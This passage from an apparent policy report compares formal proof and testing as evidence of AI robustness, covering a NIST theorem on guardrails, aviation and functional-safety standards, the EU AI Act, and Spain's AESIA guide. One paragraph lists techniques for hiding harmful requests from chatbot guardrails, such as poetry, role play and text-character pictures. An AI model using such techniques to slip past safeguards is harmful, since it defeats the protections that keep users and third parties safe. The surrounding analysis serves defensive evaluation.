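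A world model doesn't have to be exact, which is a better answer to Dickson's point about data. The grid proof needs only an upper limit on disturbances, and a cautious engineer can choose a generous one. ARIA's toolkit is meant to handle this sort of uncertainty, where the engineer knows a range but not the probabilities within it. The approach works if somebody can justify the limit. Grid operators have years of measurements to draw on, but nobody has comparable data on the effects of a new organism or on how millions of people would respond to persuasive text.

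The software proofs of October 2026 support Omohundro's prediction about cost. They don't resolve Dickson's objections, because they apply to a model of a computer. A processor is unusually easy to model compared with other parts of the physical world, since people designed it and its manual specifies what every instruction should do. ARIA chose to begin with cybersecurity, so its first applications are in the area where Dickson's objections are weakest.

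### What NIST's theorem establishes

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that block unacceptable requests. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, wrote the proof, and the final article appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

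Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, the earlier version of the article, defines a checker *C* that receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is:

for every checker *C* there is a true statement *T* such that *C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

According to the theorem, every checker leaves some true statement unproved. The theorem assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that the policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Vassilev supports the last assumption by arguing that adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden request produces a longer forbidden request.

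The proof adapts a 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
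3. This program is short. Only the number *n* varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits. If everything else, including the checker, takes 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, 10,020 bits would have produced a prompt that supposedly requires more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

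Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether the guardrails let it through. Suppose a service accepts only 100 approved questions, all of them harmless, and blocks everything else. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are truths about the length of programs that its checker can't prove. Yet no prompt can defeat this finite set of rules and get harmful content through, though the service would be of little use as a general assistant.

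Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It assumes far fewer guardrails than potentially adversarial prompts. However, because the number of prompts is finite, a table listing the right decision for each one is logically possible. The obstacle is that the table would be too large for any computer to store.

The theorem therefore limits proof but not testing. It shows only that no checker can prove every truth, which doesn't rule out proving a particular property, such as the mail program's restriction to company addresses.

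The better evidence that chatbot guardrails will keep failing is empirical. Vassilev lists many ways to hide a harmful request, including poetry, role play, extreme politeness and pictures made of text characters. The high success rates of adaptive attacks are further evidence. NIST's practical advice is based on this evidence and would be sensible without the theorem. NIST recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

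Two other papers from 2026 concern verification more directly. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* derives a limit on any sound verification system whose proofs a computer can list, however much computing power is available. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* presents an impossibility theorem about gatekeepers for AI agents.

A sound gatekeeper can't approve every safe program. Suppose a program checks the whole numbers one after another for an exception to a mathematical conjecture, and deletes all the user's files if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. For any fixed set of sound rules, some true conjectures of this kind have no proof, so the gatekeeper has to reject the corresponding programs even though they are safe. These rejections make the gatekeeper less useful, but it still never approves a dangerous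 program. The developer can often avoid a rejection by changing the design. If the program stops after the first million numbers, for example, the gatekeeper can check every case.

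## What safety standards and the EU AI Act accept as evidence of robustness

Standards for conventional software accepted formal proof alongside testing before regulators had to deal with neural networks. Some tie its use to the level of danger, and one lets developers use it instead of certain tests. The rules for AI are newer and mostly unfinished, and the EU AI Act relies on testing.

### Safety levels in IEC 61508

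IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. It applies to equipment such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each limits how often the complete safety function may fail dangerously. Developers don't have to measure this rate for the software itself. Instead, the standard grades software techniques by level, as these examples from the 2010 edition show:

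| | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Below 1 in 100 million |
| Formal methods for writing the requirements | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Formal proof for checking the software | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
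| Running and testing the software | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

A developer can omit a highly recommended technique, such as formal proof at SIL 4, but has to give reasons and agree on them with the safety assessor.

Proof matters more at the higher levels partly because they require much longer testing without a dangerous failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the SIL 1 limit takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred copies could complete in about four months. At SIL 4, the same hundred copies would need 342 years, so the assessor has to rely much more on other evidence, including proof.

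ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, gives proof less weight. Its 2018 edition defines four levels, A to D. It highly recommends requirements-based tests at every level, but it only recommends formal verification of small software units, and only at the two strictest levels, C and D.

Both standards assume that engineers design the code from written requirements, but a neural network gets its weights from training. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a separate series on functional safety and AI, was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal.

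### Proof in place of tests in aviation

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American organisation RTCA, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. It has five software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. They mainly have to show that the code does what its requirements say and that the tests have exercised it thoroughly. At level A, for example, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. None of the objectives is a target failure rate.

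A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some of these reviews and tests with formal analysis. It sets several conditions:

- The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning.
- The developer must justify the claim that the method is sound.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption.
- If proofs replace the tests that would have exercised the code, other checks must look for missing requirements, unintended flows of data and code that no requirement explains.

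Suppose a function has to keep a command *x* to an aircraft's elevator between −30 and 30 degrees. It returns 30 if *x* is above 30, −30 if *x* is below −30, and otherwise *x* itself. A tester might try −31, −30, 0, 30 and 31. A proof covers every number by taking the three cases in turn. In the third case, *x* is neither above 30 nor below −30, so it lies within the limits.

However, computers also store a value called "not a number", which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Any comparison of size with this value is false, so the function would return it unchanged, although all five tests would pass. A sound verifier that models this arithmetic won't accept the proof until the developer either adds code to handle the value or assumes that *x* never takes this value. Under DO-333, the developer has to justify such an assumption, perhaps with a second proof about the part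 of the program that supplies *x*.

Developers still have to run some tests of the compiled program on the aircraft's computer, and a proof about source code counts for that program only if they show that the compiler preserves the proven property.

Airbus used proofs in this way before DO-333, under the standard DO-178B. Its engineers wrote the requirements for small functions as exact conditions on the inputs and outputs, then used a tool called Caveat to help prove that the source code met them. These proofs replaced unit tests, which check one function at a time, for parts of the company's flight software, including software on the A380. Airbus also used other tools to calculate upper limits on running time and memory use. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues describe this experience in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) and present proof as a cost-effective alternative to testing. Proof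 suited these functions because they were small and had exact requirements.

### Machine learning in aviation

Neural networks fit poorly into DO-178C. Engineers can trace each line of conventional code to a requirement, but they can't trace individual weights in a network this way. Code coverage is also much less informative for networks. The program that runs a network can be a short loop of multiplications and additions, so one or two inputs may execute every line. Those inputs would reveal almost nothing about how a collision-avoidance network behaves if its 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

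In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, which gives guidance on machine learning that assists people or works with them as part of a team. In the process EASA calls learning assurance, the applicant defines the operating domain, shows that the data represent it, and measures performance on test data not used in training. The applicant also has to verify that the trained model is stable throughout the domain and robust in adverse conditions. EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to provide this evidence but does not require them.

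EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied this option in their 2023 report *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*, known as ForMuLA. Their example was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing from sensor data. Two of the requirements for such a network are easy to state exactly. If *f* is the estimate and *x* the sensor readings, the first is stability:

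|*f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ *r*  for every permitted error *δ*

The first requirement is that a limited sensor error changes the estimated bearing life by no more than *r* hours. The second is that the estimate must not increase if a reading that indicates wear rises and all the others stay the same. These requirements suit a verifier because nobody has to define what a worn bearing looks like.

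ForMuLA also considers formal methods at other stages, such as checking that a network keeps its properties after engineers compress it for the aircraft's computer. The leading tool in the 2026 verification competition settled every problem about component-life networks of this kind, although scale had been a concern. Neither requirement concerns accuracy, so the applicant still has to compare the estimates with the actual lives of bearings.

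Two standards organisations, EUROCAE and SAE International, are also writing a process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to guide the development and approval of aeronautical products that contain machine learning. The first edition concentrates on models that are trained before installation and don't continue to learn in flight. It was still a draft in late 2025. In November of that year, EASA opened a public consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a first step in turning its guidance into regulatory material.

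### Testing in Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in many fields. Its articles on testing and robustness apply directly to a system that recommends employees for promotion, for example, but not to a sign classifier in a car, because the version adopted in 2024 leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own laws. Legislators have to take the Act's requirements into account when they update those laws.

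Article 9 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, to test it before putting it on the market. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose. For a promotion system, the metric could be the share of employees whose recommendation changes when someone rewords their job title without changing its meaning, and the threshold could be 1%. If the provider tests the system on 299 randomly chosen employees and no recommendation changes, the result supports a rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

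The article contains no sample size or confidence level, so a provider could read it as accepting ten trials without a failure, as with the pass rule in the draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical methods. Providers must define thresholds in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the thresholds after seeing the results. But this duty doesn't clearly stop them from extending a failed test until the result improves.

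Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the robustness guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but gives no figure for any of them. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers may achieve this through backup systems as well as a better model. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, which implies that good measurements don't yet exist for every case.

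The 2024 text of the Act refers to testing and never mentions formal methods or mathematical proof. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness for which the provider has "tested and validated" the system. The technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports. For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model fail.

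The Act therefore neither requires nor forbids proof. A provider can use a proof to support a claim of appropriate robustness under Article 15, but a proof alone doesn't fulfil the duty to test under Article 9. A provider who relies entirely on tests doesn't have to explain why there is no proof, whereas a developer working to SIL 4 of IEC 61508 would.

Article 15 also separates accidental errors from attacks, which it covers under cybersecurity, and tests usually follow this division. A proof that changing each pixel by up to 3 steps cannot alter a label covers both noise and attacks within that limit. A provider could use the same proof for both parts of the article, but would still need evidence about larger disturbances and other kinds of attack.

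### How a standard creates a presumption of conformity

Someone has to decide what "appropriate" means for a particular product. The Act leaves much of this to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission describes how the procedure works:

1. The Commission asks the organisations for standards on given legal requirements.
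2. Their experts draft the standards.
3. The Commission assesses whether the result satisfies the request and the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding parts of the law. This presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers, according to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. If a robustness standard covered sensor faults but not changes in the population that the system serves, following it would create no presumption of conformity regarding those changes.

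Providers don't have to use a harmonised standard, but without one they have to show by other means that their evidence is sufficient. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including decisions about staff, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside inspector. A standard would still matter in these cases, because it could limit the provider's freedom to choose a convenient test, for instance by specifying the number of trials.

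The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The delay was one reason why the EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment moved the duties for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028.

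General-purpose models have no harmonised standards either, and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. It refers their developers to a code of practice. The code can help them comply, but the European Parliament notes that it gives no presumption of conformity.

### The robustness standard starts again

In December 2025, AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, to become the main European standard for assessing both. That plan has since changed, and by July 2026 Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 under the title "Transparency". The project page from DIN, the German standards institute, *AI trustworthiness framework*, keeps the old title, but its summary describes a transparency standard. Anyone who reads only that title could mistake the 2026 draft for a robustness standard.

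DIN records a new project for robustness, Part 5 of the same series, which began on 4 August 2026. Accuracy became a separate project, Part 4, on the same day. The main documents for a provider interested in robustness now stand as follows:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
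| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began in August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began in August 2026, no draft listed |

Only the first, the quality-management standard, is finished. The European Parliament's briefing dates its publication to October 2026, although Portail Qualité had already listed it as published in July. It tells a company how to organise its work, such as who approves a test plan and who keeps the records, so it can't replace a standard that explains how to measure robustness.

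Part 5, on robustness, starts just under 16 months before the first high-risk duties begin. For Part 2, DIN gives a project start of September 2025 and a draft date of January 2027. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear around December 2027, just as the duties begin. The experts may be faster because they can build on earlier work, but the Commission would still have to assess the finished standard and publish its reference.

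Draft standards normally go through an enquiry, in which national members and others comment, and then a formal vote. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that certain AI standards could skip the vote after a positive enquiry. The two bodies would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If the first draft on robustness omitted a minimum sample size or an explanation of when a proof is acceptable, the published standard could omit it too.

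### What the drafts say about methods

Part 5 has no text yet, so the draft on cybersecurity gives the best indication of how European standards may treat evidence. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is intended to support the part of Article 15 that covers attacks. Its chapter on verification and testing has separate headings for adversarial tests, attempts to poison the training data, and red-team tests, in which a group plays the attacker. Other headings cover what the attacker is assumed to know and the criteria for passing, but no heading mentions formal methods.

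The draft also states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and that it aims for "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation" of the risks. A provider who can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This could allow a proof as well as other tests, but the draft's structure suggests that most providers will submit records of attempted attacks. The criteria for passing are therefore important, because a rule that required testing against only a fixed list of known attacks would accept defences that adaptive attackers can break.

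CEN-CENELEC also sent out a separate draft on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. It is relevant because Article 9 makes testing a required part of risk management. A provider may therefore need several standards to plan one set of robustness tests.

International standards give proof a clearer role. In the final draft of technical specification 42119-3, ISO/IEC (2025) suggests conventional testing as "a baseline" to which organisations can add formal methods, such as model checking and theorem proving. The draft places these methods on a scale where stronger assurance generally takes more expertise, and it doesn't prescribe one approach for all AI systems. The draft went back to the committee in October 2025. Following it would not in itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

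If a solver can't settle whether a property holds, the draft advises engineers to retry with stronger conditions on the inputs, the outputs or both. This advice needs care because stronger conditions on the inputs make the proof cover fewer of them. Suppose a solver can't determine whether a sign keeps its label under every change of up to 3 pixel steps. The engineer may get a proof by reducing the limit to 2 steps, but that proof wouldn't show whether the original requirement holds. The certifier should compare the final specification with the original one, because a report that gives only the result "proved" would hide the change.

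The draft also uses "formal methods" very broadly. The objectives it gives as examples include tracking where data came from and sending alerts when performance crosses a fixed limit. Such an alert can be useful, but it is based only on past performance and proves nothing about inputs the system hasn't received.

Even a good general standard may not contain the numbers that a certifier needs. In a white paper on European AI standards, Galisai (2026) describes evaluation practice as immature and proposes that general standards define the process and the form of the evidence, while separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria. For example, a 1% rate of changed answers might be tolerable for a system that sorts office mail but not for one that detects pedestrians. Under this proposal, publishing Part 5 might not settle how robust a particular product has to be.

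### The Ombudsman's request for openness

Technical decisions about sample sizes and acceptable methods have legal consequences once the standard containing them is referenced in the Official Journal. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the public couldn't see enough of how experts make these decisions. It wanted the Commission to disclose the experts' affiliations and consultants' clients, and to publish minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work.

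The European Commission replied that the standards organisations are private and independent, and that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. Seven Commission officials observe the work without voting rights, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025. The campaigners had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, but the Commission said it held no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly.

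In the decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption* (2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. Anjinho accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards organisations for more transparency. Anjinho's office repeated this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

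Openness would help outsiders judge the evidence rules. If a future standard accepted ten trials without a failure as evidence, published minutes could show whether the experts had a statistical reason for that number or chose it to keep testing costs down. The decision doesn't require anyone to include formal proof or settle which companies or researchers should have more influence.

### AESIA's guide for providers

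In the meantime, providers can turn to guidance from national authorities. AESIA prepared its non-binding guide as part of a Spanish pilot programme in which companies try out the Act's requirements. The guide sets out six steps for assessing robustness:

1. Decide how robust the system has to be, and in what respects, and choose ways to measure this.
2. Plan experiments that use statistical, formal or empirical methods, or a combination.
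3. Carry out the plan and record the data and results.
4. Analyse the results using the chosen measures.
5. Interpret them, including how they change over time.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, return to the step that needs correcting.

The provider chooses the methods according to the system's purpose and risks. AESIA's guide is more explicit than the Act because it names formal methods as acceptable evidence. It states that testing whether a system keeps its performance under all circumstances "requires some form of formal analysis". AESIA also expects providers of high-risk systems to verify both local and global robustness, as far as the state of the art allows. The guide applies these ideas in two worked examples.

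#### The staff-promotion system

The first example is a system that ranks employees for promotion. The provider wants it to be reliable and stable, to respond to changes in its inputs only within set limits, and to base its results on the right factors. The team sets thresholds for each of these properties and collects separate test data. The team then concludes that no suitable formal method is available and combines statistical and empirical methods.

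Falling back on tests is reasonable for the system as a whole, because nobody can define exactly which employees deserve promotion, so there is no complete specification that the system could be proved to meet. But the guide doesn't explain what kind of model the provider uses or which properties the team tried to formalise. Elsewhere it suggests that tables mixing numbers, text and categories can be unsuitable for formal methods, partly because they have so many rows. The number of rows matters when checking the data, but the difficulty of a proof about a trained model depends mainly on the model, the range of possible inputs covered and the property being proved.

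A narrower property could be provable. Suppose the system calculates an employee's score as

*s* = 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*

where *a* is the rating from the latest appraisal and *b* is a measure of experience. If *a* rises by any amount *d* and *b* stays the same, *s* rises by 0.6*d*. A better appraisal can therefore never lower the score, for any employee. A real system would be more complicated, but verifiers have proved similar properties for the networks that estimate the life of aircraft components. Such a proof wouldn't show that 0.6 and 0.4 are fair weights, so the provider would still need tests and human judgement.

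The tests in the example are also weak because the provider analyses them with two measures, AUC and lift, that do not directly measure stability. AUC is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen suitable employee above a randomly chosen unsuitable one. Lift shows how much better the system's selection is than a random one. If rewording the job titles of two suitable employees makes them swap places in the ranking, the AUC stays the same, even though a different person may get the job. The provider could detect this problem by running the system on the original and reworded records and counting how many recommendations change.

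#### The false-report detector

The second example is a system that helps the police decide whether a complaint is false. The provider fears that a single word could change the result and cause officers to ignore a genuine complaint. To test this, the team selects equal numbers of true and false complaints and randomly replaces 5% of the words in each with words from a broad Spanish list. It then compares the system's answers before and after the changes.

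This is a test, and AESIA describes it as one. In a 200-word complaint, 5% is ten words. With a list of 10,000 possible replacements, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ ways to choose and replace ten words, so a million trials would cover almost none of them. Random replacements can also change the meaning. If "knife" becomes "telephone", a different label might be correct. The team would need to check that the altered complaint still deserves the same label, or use only replacements that preserve the meaning.

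The provider then adds what the guide calls an "incomplete formal, black-box and deterministic method". It has four steps:

1. Take a control group of complaints already known to be true or false.
2. Count how often certain words occur in each one.
3. Construct a function that gives the right answer for every complaint in the control group, based on these counts.
4. Compare the function's answers with the AI system's, both for the control group and for other complaints.

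The example compares the answers of two programs on selected cases, which is not a formal method by the guide's definition. According to an annex, formal methods use "firm formal proofs" to demonstrate a mathematical property over a domain. The example contains no property that must hold for every complaint in a defined set, and no argument that covers complaints outside the sample.

The technical terms don't change this. "Black-box" means the method needs no access to the AI system's internals, and "deterministic" here means the function always gives the same answer for the same counts. An "incomplete" method can leave some true properties unproved, but the word-count comparison proves no properties.

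The function's answers are also unreliable. The provider built it to be right about every complaint in the control group, but that doesn't guarantee it will be right about the next one. It also ignores word order. "My neighbour hit my brother" and "my brother hit my neighbour" contain the same words the same number of times, so the function must give both the same answer. If one is true and the other false, it will be wrong about one of them. An AI system that got both right would disagree with the function, and the comparison would count this against the system or at least raise a false alarm.

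The comparison could still be useful as a statistical test. If the two programs agree on 299 new complaints drawn at random, the provider can claim with 95% confidence that they disagree on fewer than 1% of such complaints. Agreement doesn't show that either program is right, since both may have learned the same misleading association between a word and false reports. The team could examine any disagreements by hand.

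A provider may copy the label into the technical documentation, and a buyer who reads "formal method" may assume the system has a guarantee. Calling the comparison a consistency check would avoid this misunderstanding.

A proof is possible for a small version of the original concern. Suppose the provider picks ten words in one genuine complaint and lists two acceptable synonyms for each. With three options per word, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of the complaint. At a hundredth of a second each, the AI system could process them all in about ten minutes. If the system is deterministic and labels every version "true", the provider has proved that no combination of these synonyms changes the answer for this complaint. The proof doesn't extend to other words or other complaints.

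## The argument for testing by default and proof where possible

The EU AI Act requires tests and leaves formal proof optional. A stricter rule would require tests from everyone and a formal proof wherever one is possible. The case for this rule starts with a report that European Commission scientists wrote before the Act existed.

### The Joint Research Centre's report

In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, examined how the EU could certify AI systems. They found that tools to guarantee correct behaviour were not yet available, and suggested a certification scheme that combined a risk assessment with extensive testing. The risk assessment would cover the system's effects on its surroundings and the threats from attackers. The tests would include unusual cases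 and data from outside the training process.

Hamon and colleagues gave formal verification a smaller role. They called its results promising but noted that it couldn't yet handle large networks. Later they listed it, with statistical analysis and external validation, among the techniques that good-practice guidelines could favour. Their report supplies some of the reasons for the full rule, but they didn't say that providers should prove whatever they can. The JRC also states that the report is not Commission policy.

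The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. A general rule needs evidence that every provider can produce.
2. Providers can test any system, but they can prove the required properties of only some.
3. Many required properties have no exact statement, so nobody can prove them.
4. Where a proof is feasible, it excludes failures that a finite number of tests can miss.

The first three premises support testing as the default. The fourth supports asking for a proof as well.

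### Evidence that every provider can produce

The AI Act covers products as different as staff-promotion software and medical devices. Demanding a complete proof from all of them would keep many useful systems off the market. This is a good reason to set a minimum that everyone can meet, but it doesn't mean the minimum is always enough. Medicines regulators require clinical trials even from companies that can't afford them. Similarly, for critical uses with no safe technical solution, Hamon and colleagues want a person to supervise the system and make the final decision. If a provider's tests are too weak to support a claim, the certifier should narrow the claim or refuse the certificate.

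Testing is widely available because it only requires running the system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a complete self-certification of an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. The researchers followed a public assessment catalogue and modified the program to correct its shortcomings. Technical tests revealed reliability problems that a document review alone could have missed.

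Levy and Perl add that an outside certifier can test a commercial system without seeing its internals, while a formal verifier needs the network's weights. The developer can run the verifier itself or give the certifier confidential access to the weights. Levy and Perl also write that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That is no longer true in general, since the leading tool in the 2026 verification competition proved 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters.

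Tests can be practical to run and still provide little evidence. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) propose statistical testing as the basis for certifying neural networks in aircraft, with formal proof as a possible later addition. They illustrate the process with a network that finds other aircraft in camera images. They tested the network on 379 images and did not intend to certify it. Even a perfect score on 379 independent images would only support a failure rate below about 0.8% at 95% confidence. They also divided the images into four distance ranges. If each range had the same number of images, a perfect score would only support a failure rate below about 3% for any one range.

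### Requirements without an exact statement

Hamon and colleagues use the example of a program that detects malware. The obvious requirement is:

for every malicious file *x*,  *f*(*x*) = "malicious"

Nobody has a formal definition of a malicious file or a list of all the malicious files that exist or will exist, so the formula is less exact than it looks. A definition based only on a file's contents may be impossible. A remote-control program is a support tool when a company's technicians install it and malware when a thief does, even if the two copies are identical.

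Hamon and colleagues describe a workaround in which testers modify known malware and check that the detector still recognises it. The modifications must keep the file malicious, which can be hard to ensure. This test provides evidence about variants of known malware but not about new kinds of malware.

Gariel and colleagues similarly consider it difficult or impossible to specify formally that an aircraft detection network performs well in any weather.

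Even so, the lack of a complete specification doesn't rule out every proof. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, divides AI systems into three groups:

- Systems built from explicit rules, whose parts have an exact meaning, although developers often fail to specify what the whole system should do.
- Trained systems with a formal specification, such as the collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu.
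- Trained systems without one, such as most image classifiers.

Engineers can still prove that a system in the last group gives stable outputs when its inputs change in a defined way. A simulator used to develop the system can also serve as a specification.

Terrier directs research programmes at CEA List, which develops PyRAT, and so has an interest in the success of formal methods. One of Terrier's examples is an AI system that deals with broken anchor lines on Technip Energies' offshore drilling platforms. Researchers proved that the system meets its specification within a defined operating domain and withstands realistic disturbances to its input data.

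Many whole systems therefore have inexact requirements, but this doesn't excuse a provider from proving a narrower property that can be stated exactly.

### Failures that a finite number of tests can miss

Conventional software provides the clearest evidence that proof methods find faults that testing misses. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical-device software, cites NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Before launch, engineers analysed the probe's control software with formal methods and found five timing errors that, according to the developers, tests would not have revealed. Similar errors later interrupted the probe's work in space. Three of the paper's authors work for Runtime Verification, which sells such analysis.

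Terrier calls testing fundamental but unsatisfactory, because the number of possible situations is huge and nobody has a good measure of how well a test set covers them. A proof covers every input in its stated set.

This benefit is real but limited. A proof can rest on a poor specification or a wrong model of the product, so it has to add to tests on the real product instead of replacing them all. Requiring every feasible proof could also waste money on excluding harmless errors, so "where possible" has to take cost into account.

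### Three questions that define "possible"

A certifier can decide whether to require a proof by asking three questions about each property:

1. Can someone state the property exactly, as a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs?
2. Can a sound verifier settle it within a stated time on stated hardware?
3. Is the cost proportionate to the harm that a violation could cause?

For the last question, let *K* be the cost of the proof and *H* the harm from a serious failure, both in money. Let *q* be the probability that the attempt at a proof prevents such a failure after the tests have missed it. The cost is proportionate if:

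*q* · *H* ≥ *K*

For example, a €200,000 proof that could prevent a €50 million harm is worthwhile if *q* is at least 0.4%. Nobody will know *q* precisely, but the formula shows that even a small *q* can justify a proof when the possible harm is large. The provider shouldn't set these figures alone, because patients, passengers or employees bear most of the harm.

The answers can differ between properties of the same product:

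| Property | Exact statement? | Can a verifier settle it? | Proportionate cost? | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance: never "clear" for an intruder straight ahead and approaching | Yes | Yes, within two minutes | Yes | Proof and tests |
| Insulin pump: never more than the limit in any hour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proof and tests |
| Insulin pump: blood sugar stays in a safe range | Only for a model of the patient | Sometimes | Often | Clinical tests, and a proof about the model if one succeeds |
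| Staff promotion: the best candidates get promoted | No | – | – | Tests and human judgement |
| Staff promotion: a person's sex alone never changes the result | Yes | For small networks | Usually | Proof if a verifier can settle it, and tests for indirect effects |
| Chatbot: never helps a user cause serious harm | No | – | – | Attack tests and monitoring |
| Chatbot: its mail program contacts only approved addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Proof and tests |

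### A collision-avoidance network

The properties of ACAS Xu were stated exactly from the start because, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the engineers who designed the system wrote them. Verifiers can now prove or disprove these properties quickly, and the effort required is tiny compared with the harm from a collision.

A verifier's success also depends on what the certifier asks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) reports an experiment on ACAS Xu networks that required calculating the probability of a violation, rather than determining whether one could occur. A branch-and-bound method timed out on every network tested.

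Engineers can also design the system so that checking it is easy. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. In both, a large lookup table gives the right advice for each point on a grid of situations, and this table is the specification. The method has four steps:

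1. Train a small network to reproduce the table.
2. Run the network on every grid point.
3. Store the correct advice for each point where the network is wrong in a second, smaller table.
4. In flight, consult the small table first, and use the network only if the situation isn't listed there.

The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the data, and the small table corrected the rest. The combined system is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents. The engineers checked every grid point and found that the system gives the same advice as the original table.

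The guarantee doesn't cover situations between grid points. If the table lists distances of 1,000 and 1,100 feet, the network's advice at 1,050 feet is unchecked. An earlier version of the method divided a restricted set of situations into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check each box as a whole, which covers the points in between. In either case, someone still has to show that the original table gives safe advice.

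### A dose limit in an insulin pump

Consider an insulin pump in which a neural network requests doses and a simple program limits them. Let *L* be the most insulin the pump may deliver in any hour, *d* the amount delivered in the past hour and *r* the amount the network requests. The program delivers:

min(*r*, *L* − *d*)

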